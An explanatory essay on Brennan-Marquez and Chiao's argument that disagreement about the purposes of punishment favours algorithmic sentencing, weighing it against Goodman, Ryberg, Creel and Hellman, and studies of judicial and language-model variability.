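# Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Vincent Chiao on algorithms when humans disagree on ends

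## The article and the position it reverses

"Algorithmic Decision-Making When Humans Disagree on Ends" is a 2021 article by two law professors, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Vincent Chiao, about which legal decisions public authorities should hand to machines. Brennan-Marquez and Chiao argue that disagreement about a decision's purpose is a reason to use a machine, because a person whose case depends on the opinions of whichever official hears it cannot predict the outcome. This reverses a common view that machines should not make such decisions. Their worked example is criminal sentencing.

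Brennan-Marquez and Chiao posted a draft in December 2020 on SSRN, a website where legal scholars share work ahead of publication. Its title was slightly different, *Algorithmic Decision-Making When Humans Disagree About Ends*. The final version appeared in the *New Criminal Law Review*, volume 24, issue 3, pages 275 to 300, according to Chiao's CV. Brennan-Marquez's own CV lists the article under the draft title. The first half of the article is a formal argument in which they separate determinacy from certainty and sort decisions into types, and the second half is the case study of sentencing.

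In 2021 Brennan-Marquez was an associate professor at the University of Connecticut and spent the spring as a visitor at Yale. He writes on policing, evidence and constitutional law, and had earlier consulted for HunchLab, a predictive policing product. Chiao has a law degree and a doctorate in philosophy, and works mainly on the philosophy of criminal law. He was an associate professor at the University of Toronto until 2021 and then spent a year at Harvard, according to *Vincent Chiao*, a staff profile from the University of Richmond, his next employer.

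### Handing a decision to an algorithm

An algorithm is a procedure that turns recorded facts into a result by the same steps each time. Machine delegation means giving a decision, or part of one, to such a procedure instead of a human official. A tax office delegates almost all of a decision when its software calculates what a person owes and sends the bill. A court delegates much less when a judge reads a computer's estimate and then decides as she thinks best.

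Criminal courts have so far done mostly the second. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026), a review of research on such tools, sets out the difference in simple notation. Y is a possible later event, such as a new arrest. The tool produces a prediction f(X) from recorded characteristics X, such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge forms her own prediction g(X, U, ε), where U stands for relevant things the tool has no record of, such as remorse, and ε for noise, such as the effect of her fatigue. A human judge still makes the decision D, to release or imprison. In making it, she may also weigh matters that neither prediction covers, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give deterrence and retribution as examples.

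Most of these tools are simpler than the word "AI" suggests. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use when deciding on release before trial, adds up points for nine factors. Its designers apparently took the points from a standard statistical regression and rounded them to whole numbers. Researchers usually measure how well a tool works by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen person who reoffends above a randomly chosen person who does not. On this scale, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For sentencing tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report values from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. They also point out that somebody must decide what probability counts as "high risk", and that data cannot settle this because it depends on how many people one is willing to lock up needlessly to prevent a crime.

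Ryberg (2024), in *Artificial intelligence at sentencing*, distinguishes risk assessment algorithms, which predict reoffending, from sentencing algorithms, which determine the punishment in an individual case. Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, defends the second, more ambitious kind, which he describes as software that analyses a convicted offender's case and delivers a sentence. The distinction matters a good deal for Brennan-Marquez and Chiao because the designers of a system that proposes or sets sentences have to specify, directly or through the past sentences they train it on, what makes one sentence better than another. Designers of a system that predicts rearrest need no opinion on what punishment is for, at least until they have to choose a cut-off.

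Correctional agencies across the United States routinely rely on prediction tools in parole, according to *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole* (2026). Judges have also begun to use generative AI to summarise filings and outline draft opinions. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that prediction tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, with judges often overriding the recommendation.

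### Four ends of punishment

An end is the purpose a decision is meant to serve. Lawyers and philosophers usually list four for punishment. Retribution gives offenders what they deserve, in proportion to the wrong and to their blame for it. Deterrence uses the threat of punishment to discourage crime, both by the offender and by others who hear about the case. Incapacitation prevents crime by physical restraint, normally prison. Rehabilitation aims to change the offender, through treatment, education or work, so that he stops offending.

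Suppose a 20-year-old with an opioid addiction and two earlier convictions for theft breaks into an empty house and takes a laptop. Burglaries in the town have doubled in a year, and the local paper is following the case. A judge who cares about desert gives him six months, because the loss was small, nobody was hurt and his addiction arguably lessens the blame. A second, intent on deterrence, gives him two years because the town is watching. A third, who thinks prison is there to keep dangerous people off the street, gives him four years because his youth and record both make another burglary more likely. A fourth wants him off drugs and orders probation with residential treatment instead of prison.

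The figures are invented, but the differences between them do not depend on any disagreement about the facts. All four judges can accept the same file and even the same risk score. Better prediction would not bring them to agreement, because they would respond to the score differently. If it were 60 per cent, the third judge would see a reason to add years, the fourth would see a reason to pay for treatment, and a strict retributivist would consider it irrelevant.

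Few real judges are as pure as these, and the law does not generally require them to be. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's highest court required a warning before judges use algorithmic risk assessments at sentencing. The *Harvard Law Review*'s 2017 comment on the case describes a judge's job as covering both the appropriate punishment for the offence and the risk the offender poses. Each judge must still decide how to weigh one against the other.

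### The familiar position

Brennan-Marquez and Chiao start from what they call a familiar answer to the question of which tasks to give to machines. On this answer, machines can in principle carry out tasks whose ends are uncontroversial, but it is inappropriate to delegate tasks when humans lack consensus about the ends, because a machine seems unlikely to succeed if even the experts cannot agree on what the task is.

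This position makes sense because designers of a machine need a goal and a way to check whether the machine meets it, and agreement among experts supplies both. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi concentrate on risk assessment partly because rearrest is a fairly clear benchmark, while the appropriateness of a damages award is hard to measure at all. A second worry is about authority more than feasibility. A programmer who picks one of the four ends for the burglar's case has settled, for every court that uses the software, a question on which judges and citizens still disagree.

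The public seems to lean the same way. Chicago Booth, the business school, describes findings by its researchers Berkeley Dietvorst and Daniel Bartels that most people object to automating "morally relevant" choices, those that may harm people or limit their rights, because they think humans are better equipped to make the trade-offs involved. A related assumption among lawyers is based on complexity. Bagaric and Wolf (2018), in *Sentencing by Computer*, report the belief that only a human versed in law and human behaviour could weigh witness credibility, legal rules and competing legal objectives together. They think that algorithms able to handle many variables cast doubt on this belief. They may well be right about complexity, but somebody still has to decide what the computer should aim at, so their reply doesn't answer the objection from disagreement.

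### Goodman on hard choices

Goodman argues more carefully for a limit on machines in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), published in the same year as the article. Goodman adopts the philosopher Ruth Chang's account of what makes a choice hard. In a hard choice, one option is better in some respects, the other is better in others, and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Chang explains this by saying that the options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

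Chang argues for this fourth relation with an example about desserts. Let A be a slice of apple pie and B a lemon sorbet, and suppose you have tasted both and find neither tastier. Now add whipped cream to the pie and call the result A+, which you like better than A. If A and B were equally good, A+ would have to be better than B, but you may not find it so. In that case, A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good. The obvious rival explanation is that you don't know which is better. Chang answers that you are the authority on how things taste to you and have just tried both.

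Goodman applies this to machine learning, where designers train a system against an objective function that scores each result with a single number. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If the two desserts are on a par, then, no assignment of numbers represents them correctly. The same is true of any other options on a par, which might include a year in prison and a year of compulsory treatment. On Chang's view, a person facing such a choice commits to one option, and by putting her will behind it she gives herself a reason she did not have before. Goodman concludes that AI cannot resolve hard choices, and that people should not want it to.

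Goodman's own example is a hiring algorithm that has to be fair between men and women. Fairness could mean applying the same rules to everyone or looking at the outcomes for each group. Computer scientists have proposed more than twenty definitions. Goodman cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that three natural conditions cannot in general all hold at once, even approximately. One requires that scores mean the same thing for each group, and the other two require a balance in average scores. He regards the rival conceptions of fairness as on a par. Only people can commit to one, which they can then build into a system.

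This is close to the familiar position, but Goodman's limit comes from the hardness of a choice, not from disagreement about it. One person alone with a dessert menu can face a hard choice. A society can also be split over an easy one, as in the disputes he mentions over climate change and over vaccines and autism, where one side has simply got the science wrong. His limit applies only to choosing the standard, and he allows that a machine may apply the standard once people have committed to it. A sentencing commission that argued for a year, settled on a weighting of the four ends and had engineers program it would have made that commitment itself. Goodman might still say that every hard case calls for a fresh commitment, but nothing in his argument about numbers shows that it does.

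Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, adds a difficulty separate from both sides of this comparison. She calls disagreement a political problem and distinguishes it from normative uncertainty, which is not knowing what one ought to do. A judge may be unsure whether desert or deterrence should govern a case even if nobody disagrees with her. Cox argues that building a machine usually means fixing its objectives in advance, which can rule out a rational response to such doubt. Simply picking an objective ignores how much is at stake if it is the wrong one. Her warning also applies to the sentencing commission, because a vote can end its members' disagreement while leaving them all uncertain.

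### The reversal

Brennan-Marquez and Chiao accept that people disagree about ends but deny that this is a reason against delegating tasks to machines. They write that disagreement about the nature of a task "should be prima facie grounds for machine-delegation, not against it". Prima facie grounds count in favour of something, but other reasons can outweigh them.

Brennan-Marquez and Chiao are concerned with fairness to the person affected. They call a decision-making environment indeterminate when the people deciding disagree about ends, and they think this is unfair to non-repeat players, who meet the system too rarely for good and bad luck to even out. Most defendants are in that position. Whether the young burglar gets probation or four years depends on which judge hears his case. A machine that combined the judges' views into one rule for every case would remove that source of luck.

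The claim holds only "to the extent" that machine decisions really do aggregate across different views about which end to pursue. A risk score handed to a judge does not do this, since she remains free to use it for whatever end she favours, so the claim does not cover most of the tools that American courts now have. The claim also does not depend on machines being wiser than judges. Thomsen argues that well-designed automated sentencing would come nearer to the just sentence than human sentencers do, which presupposes that there is a just sentence. Brennan-Marquez and Chiao can leave that question open, because a defendant can gain from knowing what to expect even where nobody can show that the expected sentence is the right one.

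They also present predictability as one advantage to be weighed with the other virtues and drawbacks of machine decisions. Someone who thinks a sentencing algorithm would be too opaque, or would repeat old racial biases, can agree that predictability is an advantage and still oppose the algorithm. A legislature could likewise keep its human judges, though it would then have to count the role of luck in sentencing as a drawback of keeping them.

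## Why disagreement about ends makes outcomes unpredictable

### Determinacy and certainty

An outcome can be hard to predict because nobody knows enough, or because the people deciding want different things. Brennan-Marquez and Chiao appear to have this difference in mind when they distinguish certainty from determinacy. Their abstract does not define certainty, but the most natural reading is that a decision is certain if, once someone has picked an end, the available facts show which option serves it best. A decision is determinate if the people making it agree on the end.

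They also sort decisions into types. Crossing the two properties gives four, which is again a reconstruction, with invented examples:

| | The deciders agree on the end | The deciders disagree about the end |
|---|---|---|
| The facts show what serves it | Calculating the tax due on a salary | Giving one kidney to either the youngest patient or the one who has waited longest |
| The facts leave this open | Choosing where to search for a missing hiker | Sentencing a burglar |

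The rescuers all want to find the hiker, and if they disagree about whether he followed the river or the ridge, a footprint could settle it. More evidence wouldn't settle the hospital committee's disagreement, because its members already know both patients' ages and when each joined the list, and they disagree about which should matter more. Even a patient who knows these facts can't tell whether she will get the kidney until she learns who has the casting vote. Sentencing involves both disagreement about ends and uncertainty about facts. Judges disagree about whether to aim at deterrence, and those who do often don't know whether a second year in prison would deter anyone whom the first would not.

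Brennan-Marquez and Chiao call both properties epistemic, meaning they concern what people know or believe. An indeterminate decision may therefore have a right answer that some of the deciders have missed. Legal theorists often use "determinacy" differently, for how far the law itself fixes an outcome. Surden (2011), in *The Variable Determinacy Thesis*, observes that determinacy in this sense varies across parts of the law and builds a model for comparing decisions by it. In American sentencing policy, as the legal scholar Jacob Schuman explains, "determinate" sentencing uses rules and "indeterminate" sentencing relies on standards. A rule might be two years for every burglary, and a standard might be whatever term suits the offence and the offender. Four judges with four theories of punishment will hand down identical sentences if a statute gives them no choice, so disagreement about ends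 makes outcomes unpredictable only where the deciders have discretion.

### From disagreement to a lottery

With that condition added, the argument for machine delegation has five steps:

1. People affected by a decision should be able to predict how it will come out.
2. Where the deciders disagree about the end and are free to act on their own views, the outcome depends on who decides.
3. For someone who faces the system once and cannot choose the decider, this works as a lottery.
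4. A machine that combined the deciders' views into one rule for every case would end the lottery.
5. Disagreement about ends therefore counts in favour of machine delegation, other things equal.

The lottery also depends on how courts assign cases. In a county with only one judge, a local lawyer knows her habits and can tell a client what to expect. The client may still get three times the sentence he would have got across the county line. His complaint is then that the courts treat him differently from someone who did the same thing. The late legal scholar Dan Markel worked on this complaint in a long unpublished manuscript, *Luck or Law*. Hessick (2025), in *Equality and Justice*, describes the manuscript as building on a principle of equal treatment. Brennan-Marquez and Chiao base their argument on predictability instead. A single rule would provide both equal treatment and predictability,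 while having one judge per county can provide predictability without equal treatment.

Predictions also have to come early enough to be useful. Someone deciding whether to burgle a house or accept a plea offer needs to know the likely sentence before choosing. A defendant who learns his judge's name on the morning of the hearing can perhaps guess his sentence well, but too late to help with either decision.

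### Three judges and a hundred cases

Suppose a court assigns each case at random to one of three judges. For the same burglar, one judge would give 12 months, another 24 and the third 60. The mean sentence is 32 months, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 20 months.

A lawyer who handles 100 such cases will barely notice the spread. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases, so hers is 20 divided by 10, or about 2 months. Her clients' average sentence will fall between 28 and 36 months about 95 per cent of the time. But each client is sentenced only once, and none of them gets the average of 32 months. Two in three get a shorter sentence, and the rest get one nearly twice as long as the average.

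A machine that always gives 32 months and one that always gives 60 both reduce the spread to zero. But every defendant should prefer the three judges to the 60-month machine, however much he hates uncertainty, because none of them would give him more than 60 months and two would give him less. Predictability is therefore a reason to have a single rule, but it doesn't determine which rule to have.

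Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation*, make a similar point about proposals to let AI interpret legal texts. They imagine a method that always reads a text in favour of the party with the longer name. It would be cheap, open to everyone and perfectly predictable, but nobody would accept it as law. This is a good counterexample to the view of one of their opponents, the lawyer Jack Kieffaber, that the other goals of interpretation are "really predictability in disguise".

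Brennan-Marquez and Chiao do not make his mistake, since they claim an advantage only for machines that aggregate. But aggregation needs its own justification. A plausible one is that when nobody can show which of the three judges has the right end, a rule that draws on all three avoids treating two judges' views as worthless without a reason. How to combine the views is a separate problem, and the mean is only one option.

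Ryberg (2023), in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that even a rule at the mean would be an improvement. He is responding to Chiao's earlier proposal for an advisory algorithm that would show judges how they and their colleagues have sentenced similar cases. Ryberg grants that sentences would then cluster more closely around the existing mean. But he points out that many retributivists think existing sentences are far too harsh. One of the most influential, Andreas von Hirsch, holds that even the most serious crimes should seldom be punished with more than five years in prison.

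The three judges show how this objection works. If the burglar deserves 12 months, the judges over-punish by 0, 12 and 48 months, an average of 20, and the machine over-punishes everyone by 20. The total amount of undeserved prison time is the same, but the one defendant in three who used to get the right sentence no longer does. If the burglar deserves 24 months, however, the judges are wrong by 16 months on average and the machine by only 8.

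The first of two replies to Ryberg is that a month of undeserved prison may be worse for someone who has already served many. Ryberg considers this but sets it aside because he finds it hard to justify and knows of nobody who has defended it. Yet it does not seem outlandish to think it better for three people to serve 20 undeserved months each than for one to serve 48, another 12 and the third none.

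The other reply is that equal sentences for equal crimes may matter in themselves, even when the sentences are too long. Ryberg objects that nobody knows how to weigh this kind of equality against punishing at the right level. If equality always came first, a court that had wrongly given one petty thief 20 years would have to give the next one 20 years too. Always putting the right level first would let a tiny improvement in the average sentence justify any amount of disparity. These difficulties are real, but they arise only when the two values conflict. If a machine replaces three judges without changing the average sentence or the total over-punishment, giving equality even a little weight is enough to favour the machine.

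Chiao has also argued that people should compare computers with existing practice rather than with an ideal no court has achieved. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter written in reply to him, accepts that an incremental gain can be worth having but argues that we must know the ideal to recognise a gain. The example of the machine that always gives 60 months suggests that this is largely right. We can measure a fall in the spread of sentences without a theory of punishment, but to call the change an overall improvement we need some view of how long burglars should spend in prison.

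### Whether a lottery can be fair

A lottery of judges is not obviously unfair, since people often draw lots in order to be fair. Loi, Heidari and Herlitz propose a test in the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness' *Abstracts* (2020). They say that people have fair equality of chances if those who are alike in the features that justify an outcome also have the same statistical prospects. They designed the test for decisions based on predictions, but random assignment of judges would also pass it, because every burglar with the same file has one chance in three of each sentence.

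The philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness gives lotteries a stronger defence. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on AI systems, uses his idea that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. Suppose two patients need the same kidney and one has a claim twice as strong. If doctors always give it to the patient with the stronger claim, the other gets nothing, although he has a claim too. A weighted draw would give them chances of two thirds and one third. The talk concludes that AI systems which allocate things among people need some randomness.

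One could extend this idea to ends. If a third of the judges believe in retribution, assigning judges by lottery means that about a third of the cases are decided on retributive grounds. But a prison term, unlike a kidney, can be split, since a court can choose a term between 12 and 60 months. Giving one burglar a short sentence also doesn't prevent the court from giving another burglar one. And patients in a kidney lottery bear the risk for the sake of their own claims, whereas defendants would bear it so that each theory of punishment is applied in some cases. Broome's idea fits better where the ends call for different kinds of sentence, such as prison and treatment at home, which have no obvious midpoint.

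Fairness between ends does not require a fresh draw for each defendant. A legislature could draw lots among the ends once and apply the winning end to every burglar from then on. That would give each end a fair chance and let defendants know what to expect.

Courts are hostile to openly random decisions. Grimmelman and colleagues list several judges who were sanctioned for deciding by coin flip, including one in New York who set the length of a sentence that way. A defendant randomly assigned to one of two judges may face the same odds as he would with a coin, but the judge can give him reasons for her decision. Some theorists are more sympathetic to chance. Grimmelman and colleagues quote Bernard Harcourt, who would leave decisions about punishment to a coin toss when social science and principle offer no further guidance. But in an indeterminate decision, each judge has a principle to apply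 and thinks her colleagues are applying the wrong one.

In *The Trial Lottery*, Brennan-Marquez, Brown and Henderson (2021) propose a lottery for the criminal courts. Because jury trials have given way to plea bargains, in which a defendant pleads guilty on agreed terms, they want courts to select a small percentage of these cases at random and hold a jury trial anyway. The punishment could not exceed the terms of the plea. They expect the lottery to make plea bargaining less one-sided and to expose patterns in how police investigate and prosecutors charge.

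This is mostly consistent with calling randomization in sentencing intolerable. Because of the cap, a defendant knows the worst that can happen before he signs, and the draw can only leave his punishment the same or reduce it. The draw also keeps prosecutors from learning in advance which cases will go to trial, preparing those, and neglecting the rest. A lottery of judges has no cap short of the legal maximum and serves no comparable purpose. Still, if two people accept the same plea for the same crime, the draw alone could leave one acquitted and the other in prison. Someone who objects to unpredictability can accept that more easily than someone who, like Markel, objects to unequal treatment.

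Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, question whether people have any general right to predict decisions about them. They write mainly about employers and lenders. Applicants have an interest in being able to plan, and an employer who advertises certain qualifications may owe it to them to judge them on those, but Creel and Hellman base that duty on the applicants' reliance on the advertisement. Their doubts carry less weight in criminal law. In an earlier summary for the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness, they note that the law permits arbitrary criteria in employment but not in criminal sentencing. A defendant also can't take his case to another state the way a jobseeker can apply to another firm.

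### One rule for everyone

Creel and Hellman's main argument is about what happens when one algorithm replaces many human decision-makers. They imagine a hiring manager who will interview only candidates with purple shoelaces. They argue that this silly rule does not normally wrong the people she turns away, who can apply to employers with other quirks. If one piece of software applied the same rule across a whole industry, the same people would be rejected everywhere. They report that over a third of Fortune 100 companies use the same product to screen candidates.

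Suppose each of ten employers has an even chance of rejecting a particular applicant. The chance that all ten reject her is about one in a thousand if they decide independently, but one in two if they all use the same software. Creel and Hellman therefore recommend breaking up the uniformity, for example by adding some randomness to the algorithm, which is close to the opposite of what Brennan-Marquez and Chiao want.

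The best reply is that Creel and Hellman describe a harm to people who try repeatedly, such as someone applying for ten jobs, while the argument from disagreement is about people who face a decision once. A defendant gets one sentence for one offence, so variety among judges does not help him once he has been assigned a judge who gives 60 months.

The reply is weaker where the legal system offers a second try. A defendant who appeals wants a fresh look at his case, and gains nothing if the appeal court consults the same machine. A single rule also distributes errors differently. Suppose a third of judges wrongly add 36 months when an offender is homeless, and a machine that averages their practice adds 12 months for every homeless offender. The expected punishment is the same, but every homeless offender is now punished too much. However, a legislature can correct one formula much more easily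 than the habits of a few hundred judges, provided somebody notices the mistake.

### Machines that give different answers

A machine ends the lottery only if it gives the same answer to the same case. A fixed formula, such as the nine-factor points score that American courts use before trial, does this. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, may give different answers because they produce text by repeatedly estimating how likely each possible next word is, and chatbots then usually pick among the likely words at random.

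Grimmelman and colleagues tested how much this and other details matter by repeating experiments by people who favour using the models in court. One experiment concerned a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of the marriage up to the date when either spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the petition and filed again years later, and millions of dollars depended on which date counted. Two law professors, Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, had asked an OpenAI model, which gave "second" a probability of 94.72 per cent and "first" 0.68 per cent. When Grimmelman and colleagues asked a later version, it gave "first" more than twice the probability of "second".

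The later version's answer also changed with the wording. It favoured "first" by two to one when the sentence referred to "the filing", and "second" by five to one when the sentence referred to "the date of the filing". When the researchers made the question multiple choice, most versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 tended to choose option A, whichever answer was listed there. GPT-4 models were less sensitive to the order, but their answers changed with the spouses' names. The models did not commit to an answer about 80 per cent of the time when Mark was paying Jennie, and about 50 per cent when Jennie was paying Mark.

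In another test, Grimmelman and colleagues repeated a federal judge's conversation with ChatGPT. The judge had asked for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", then whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts, and ChatGPT had answered yes. When the researchers asked the same two questions, it answered no. They traced the difference to chance variations in the first answer. If the definition ended its list of examples with "other features", ChatGPT was three times as likely to answer yes as no.

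They also reran Arbel and Hoffman's analysis of whether "flood" in an insurance policy covers man-made disasters. The analysis measures how closely models associate different words. They kept the same models and data but varied two technical settings, giving four combinations. One result supported the appeal court's decision in the real case, one contradicted it, one was inconclusive, and one failed the method's own quality check.

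All of these models are now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current one would change its answer. A model whose answers varied between 30 and 34 months would also still be far more predictable than the alternative, the three judges.

A court can reduce purely random variation in a model's answers fairly simply, by running the model many times on one case and averaging the results. If the answers varied as widely as the three judges' sentences, the average of 100 runs would have a standard error of about 2 months. The defendant's sentence would then be as predictable as the average sentence across 100 of his lawyer's clients, which no court could arrange with human judges.

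Repeated runs do not remove the effects of wording, names or the choice of model, since the same bias may affect every run. A court could choose one version of the model and one form of question in advance. Grimmelman and colleagues reply that this would make the answers consistent but no less arbitrary, like those of the machine that always gives 60 months. They add that many of the details depend on the particular dispute, so the parties would have to guess how the court will phrase its question. The parties would have less to guess in routine sentencing, where a court could ask the same questions about every burglary, than in a dispute over an unusual contract.

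The lawyer Adam Unikowsky, an enthusiast for AI judges, worries that a single system would lose the intellectual diversity of the judiciary, so he suggests adding a "random ideological factor" to its decisions. This would bring back some of the unpredictability, and the burglar's sentence would again depend on chance. Grimmelman and colleagues object that diversity is valuable because judges approach cases differently, whether or not they reach different results. Unikowsky also suggests having the AI flag cases that would come out differently under different philosophies, which fits Brennan-Marquez and Chiao's argument much better. A court that did this before sentencing would at least know which of its decisions are indeterminate.

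## Combining competing ends in criminal sentencing

Sentencing suits Brennan-Marquez and Chiao's argument because judges often have wide discretion over which end to pursue, and the law has seldom specified how they should choose. Hessick cites the legal scholar Russell Covey, who observes that before sentencing guidelines, American judges regularly acknowledged retribution, deterrence and rehabilitation as purposes of sentencing but had no formal standards to apply.

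The abstract of *Algorithmic Decision-Making When Humans Disagree About Ends* does not specify a formula for the algorithm to use. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, quotes Brennan-Marquez and Chiao as writing that the promise of algorithms is not that they will "resolve these fundamental disagreements" but that they will make decisions consistent and predictable. Presumably, the algorithm would apply one settled combination of the ends to every case while judges and citizens kept arguing about what punishment is for.

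### How much depends on the judge

The argument assumes that outcomes vary a good deal from judge to judge. Ryberg cites a four-year study in Nebraska in which one judge gave drug offenders prison sentences twice as long as a colleague's in similar cases. He also cites similar findings from Massachusetts and California.

Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer much more detail in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, though about bail. They studied 22,361 cases from 2020 to 2025 in Harris County, Texas. In each case, one of 21 magistrates decided whether to release the defendant on a personal bond, which is a promise to return to court, or to require money first. They modelled each magistrate's decisions with small decision trees, short chains of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age, charge and earlier warrants. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree at most five questions deep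 matched at least 85 per cent of their decisions.

They had first removed the cases that no good decision tree could predict, about 18 per cent of the total. They read the records of 100 of these cases and found errors on forms, criminal histories from other counties, and details missing from the data, such as how violent an assault had been.

Most magistrates therefore behaved rather like algorithms, but like different ones. To measure the difference, Manchanda and colleagues matched a case with two similar cases, one decided by the same magistrate and one by a different magistrate. They did this about 1,000 times for each pair of magistrates. The same magistrate reached the same result about 76 per cent of the time, and a different magistrate did so about 55 per cent of the time.

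The researchers describe 55 per cent as close to random guessing, which is a little misleading. Magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of all cases, so two decisions drawn at random would match about 71 per cent of the time. The 55 per cent figure is probably lower because the comparison counts every pair of magistrates equally, however few cases they heard. The gap between 76 and 55 per cent is more informative because both figures start from the same cases, but removing the unpredictable cases probably makes the magistrates look more consistent than they are. The cases also match only on recorded facts.

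Disagreement about ends is only one possible cause of the gap. Random inconsistency is not a good explanation, because it would lower both figures. Bias could explain part of it, since whether the defendant was African American was among the 15 most important variables for 12 of the 21 magistrates. The models of two magistrates disagreed in 94 per cent of cases with a defendant aged 24 or younger. Perhaps only one of the two considered youth a reason for leniency, or they had different beliefs about how often young people reoffend. Bail has narrower aims than punishment, mainly getting defendants back to court and protecting the public. If magistrates differ this much with so little room to disagree about ends, some of the differences between sentencing judges probably have other causes.

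Pruss (2021), in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion*, describes an experiment in which Spamann and Klöhn gave federal judges invented cases and varied how strongly precedent supported the defendant and how appealing his personal characteristics were. The characteristics predicted the decisions better than precedent did, although the judges mentioned only the law in their written reasons.

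A defendant cannot predict his sentence when judges sentence differently, whether they differ because of bias or principle. But the cause matters to anyone designing a machine to combine their views, because a judge who believes in rehabilitation has some claim to influence the result, unlike one who dislikes the defendant's race.

### Ways of combining judges' views

The simplest way to combine competing ends is to have an algorithm learn from past sentences, as in Chiao's earlier proposal for an advisory algorithm. As Ryberg describes it, each judge would still have to give reasons, and the algorithm would then learn from her sentence. A binding version would fit Brennan-Marquez and Chiao's 2021 argument better, because judges who were only advised could go on pursuing their own ends.

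Even this method involves a choice that looks merely technical but affects the length of sentences. A model trained to minimise squared error will predict the mean of past sentences for similar cases, while one trained to minimise absolute error will predict the median. For the three judges who would give 12, 24 and 60 months, the mean is 32 and the median 24, so the sentence can differ by eight months because of a setting that few legislators have heard of. Using past sentences also gives more influence to judges who hear more cases. If the harshest judge hears half the cases and the others a quarter each, the mean rises to 39 months.

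An algorithm that learns from biased sentences will repeat the bias. Ryberg considers replacing the actual sentences in the data with the ones judges ought to have given. But somebody would have to work out the right sentence for a great many cases, and if the results were far from current law, no legal system would suddenly adopt them. He calls this a dilemma because actual sentences are usable as data but may be wrong, while ideal ones would be hardly usable.

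A court could instead ask its judges directly. Robinson describes a system by Freedman and colleagues for matching kidney donors with patients. They asked people which patient characteristics should count and how to trade them off, then combined the answers into weights for the matching algorithm. Judges could similarly all sentence the same set of hypothetical burglary cases, which would at least give each judge an equal say.

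Suppose that seven of ten judges would give a burglar 24 months in prison and the other three would send him home for treatment. The median sentence is 24 months, the same as it would be without the three. The mean is about 17 months, which takes account of their view but is too short for the seven and still imprisons a burglar the three wanted treated at home. Averaging sentences can therefore produce one that serves no end particularly well.

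However, the median excludes a minority's prejudices as well as its principles. If three of the ten judges add a year for Black defendants, the mean rises by 3.6 months for them but the median does not change. The median also gives judges less reason to exaggerate. A judge who wants 24 months could report 60 to raise the mean, but doing so would not change the median.

A system could also average the judges' priorities. In a research summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, researchers show that this gives a minority less than its proportional share of decisions, and that the share depends on how far the groups disagree. Suppose 70 per cent of judges care only about desert and 30 per cent only about reform, so the system weights desert at 0.7 and reform at 0.3. Where the two conflict, the system favours reform only if the case for it is more than two and a third times as strong as the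 case for desert. If the strength of each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, that happens in about 21 per cent of conflicts. Assigning judges by lottery would let the minority decide 30 per cent. Averaging therefore makes sentences more predictable for defendants but gives supporters of reform less influence than a lottery would.

Designers must also decide whether to combine conclusions or the reasons for them. Cox cites work by Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager on the paradoxes this creates in courts with several judges. For example, a law might allow prison only if the offender deserves it and it would prevent further crime. One judge thinks both conditions are met, another thinks only the first is, and a third thinks only the second is. Two of the three would vote against prison, so a machine that combines votes on the outcome orders probation. But two of the three accept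 each condition, so a machine that combines votes on the reasons orders prison.

Finally, a legislature could set the weights itself. For the burglar with the opioid addiction, retribution called for 6 months, deterrence for 24, incapacitation for 48 and rehabilitation for no prison at all. If the legislature gave these ends weights of 50, 20, 20 and 10 per cent, he would get about 17 months. Anyone could check the calculation and campaign to change the weights. Legislators would decide how much weight to give a minority view, and could give it none. Biased past sentences would not affect the weights, but the estimate of how dangerous the burglar is could still be biased if its designers relied on arrest records.

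### Why risk scores do not combine ends

Prediction tools such as COMPAS, the one at issue in *State v. Loomis*, estimate risk and do not combine the competing ends of sentencing. COMPAS compares a defendant with past offenders on 137 factors and produces a risk score from 1 to 10. Pruss points out that some of the factors, such as education and family relationships, have nothing to do with past crimes. A court that lengthens a sentence because of these factors assumes that the purpose of punishment is to control crime, since leaving school early does not make anyone deserve a longer sentence.

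Risk scores may not change sentencing much. As Pruss acknowledges, judges were already allowed to consider the risk of reoffending, and the judge who sentenced Loomis said he would have given the same sentence without the score. If a legislature made sentences follow the score automatically, they would become predictable, but because the legislature had dropped retribution rather than combined it with other ends.

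### The federal Sentencing Guidelines

The United States has tried to make sentences more uniform without AI. In a 1973 book, the federal judge Marvin Frankel called discretionary sentencing lawless and proposed that a commission write a detailed chart. Congress largely followed his advice in the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. The resulting Guidelines include a table of 258 boxes, one for each combination of 43 offence levels and six criminal history categories. The judge works out the level and category, then finds a range in the matching box, such as 24 to 30 months. If a defendant's lawyer can predict the right box, the defendant has a far better idea of his sentence than if he faced anything from 12 to 60 months.

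The commission that wrote the Guidelines had to deal with disagreement about the ends of punishment. According to Pruss, it avoided choosing between just deserts and crime control by assuming that pursuing just deserts would also help control crime. It counted criminal history but excluded characteristics such as age and race, even where these predict reoffending. This is encouraging for Brennan-Marquez and Chiao, since it shows that people can agree on a table of punishments without agreeing on what punishment is for. But a uniform rule can also spread an injustice. The Guidelines required longer sentences for crack cocaine than for powder, which led to harsher punishment of Black defendants.

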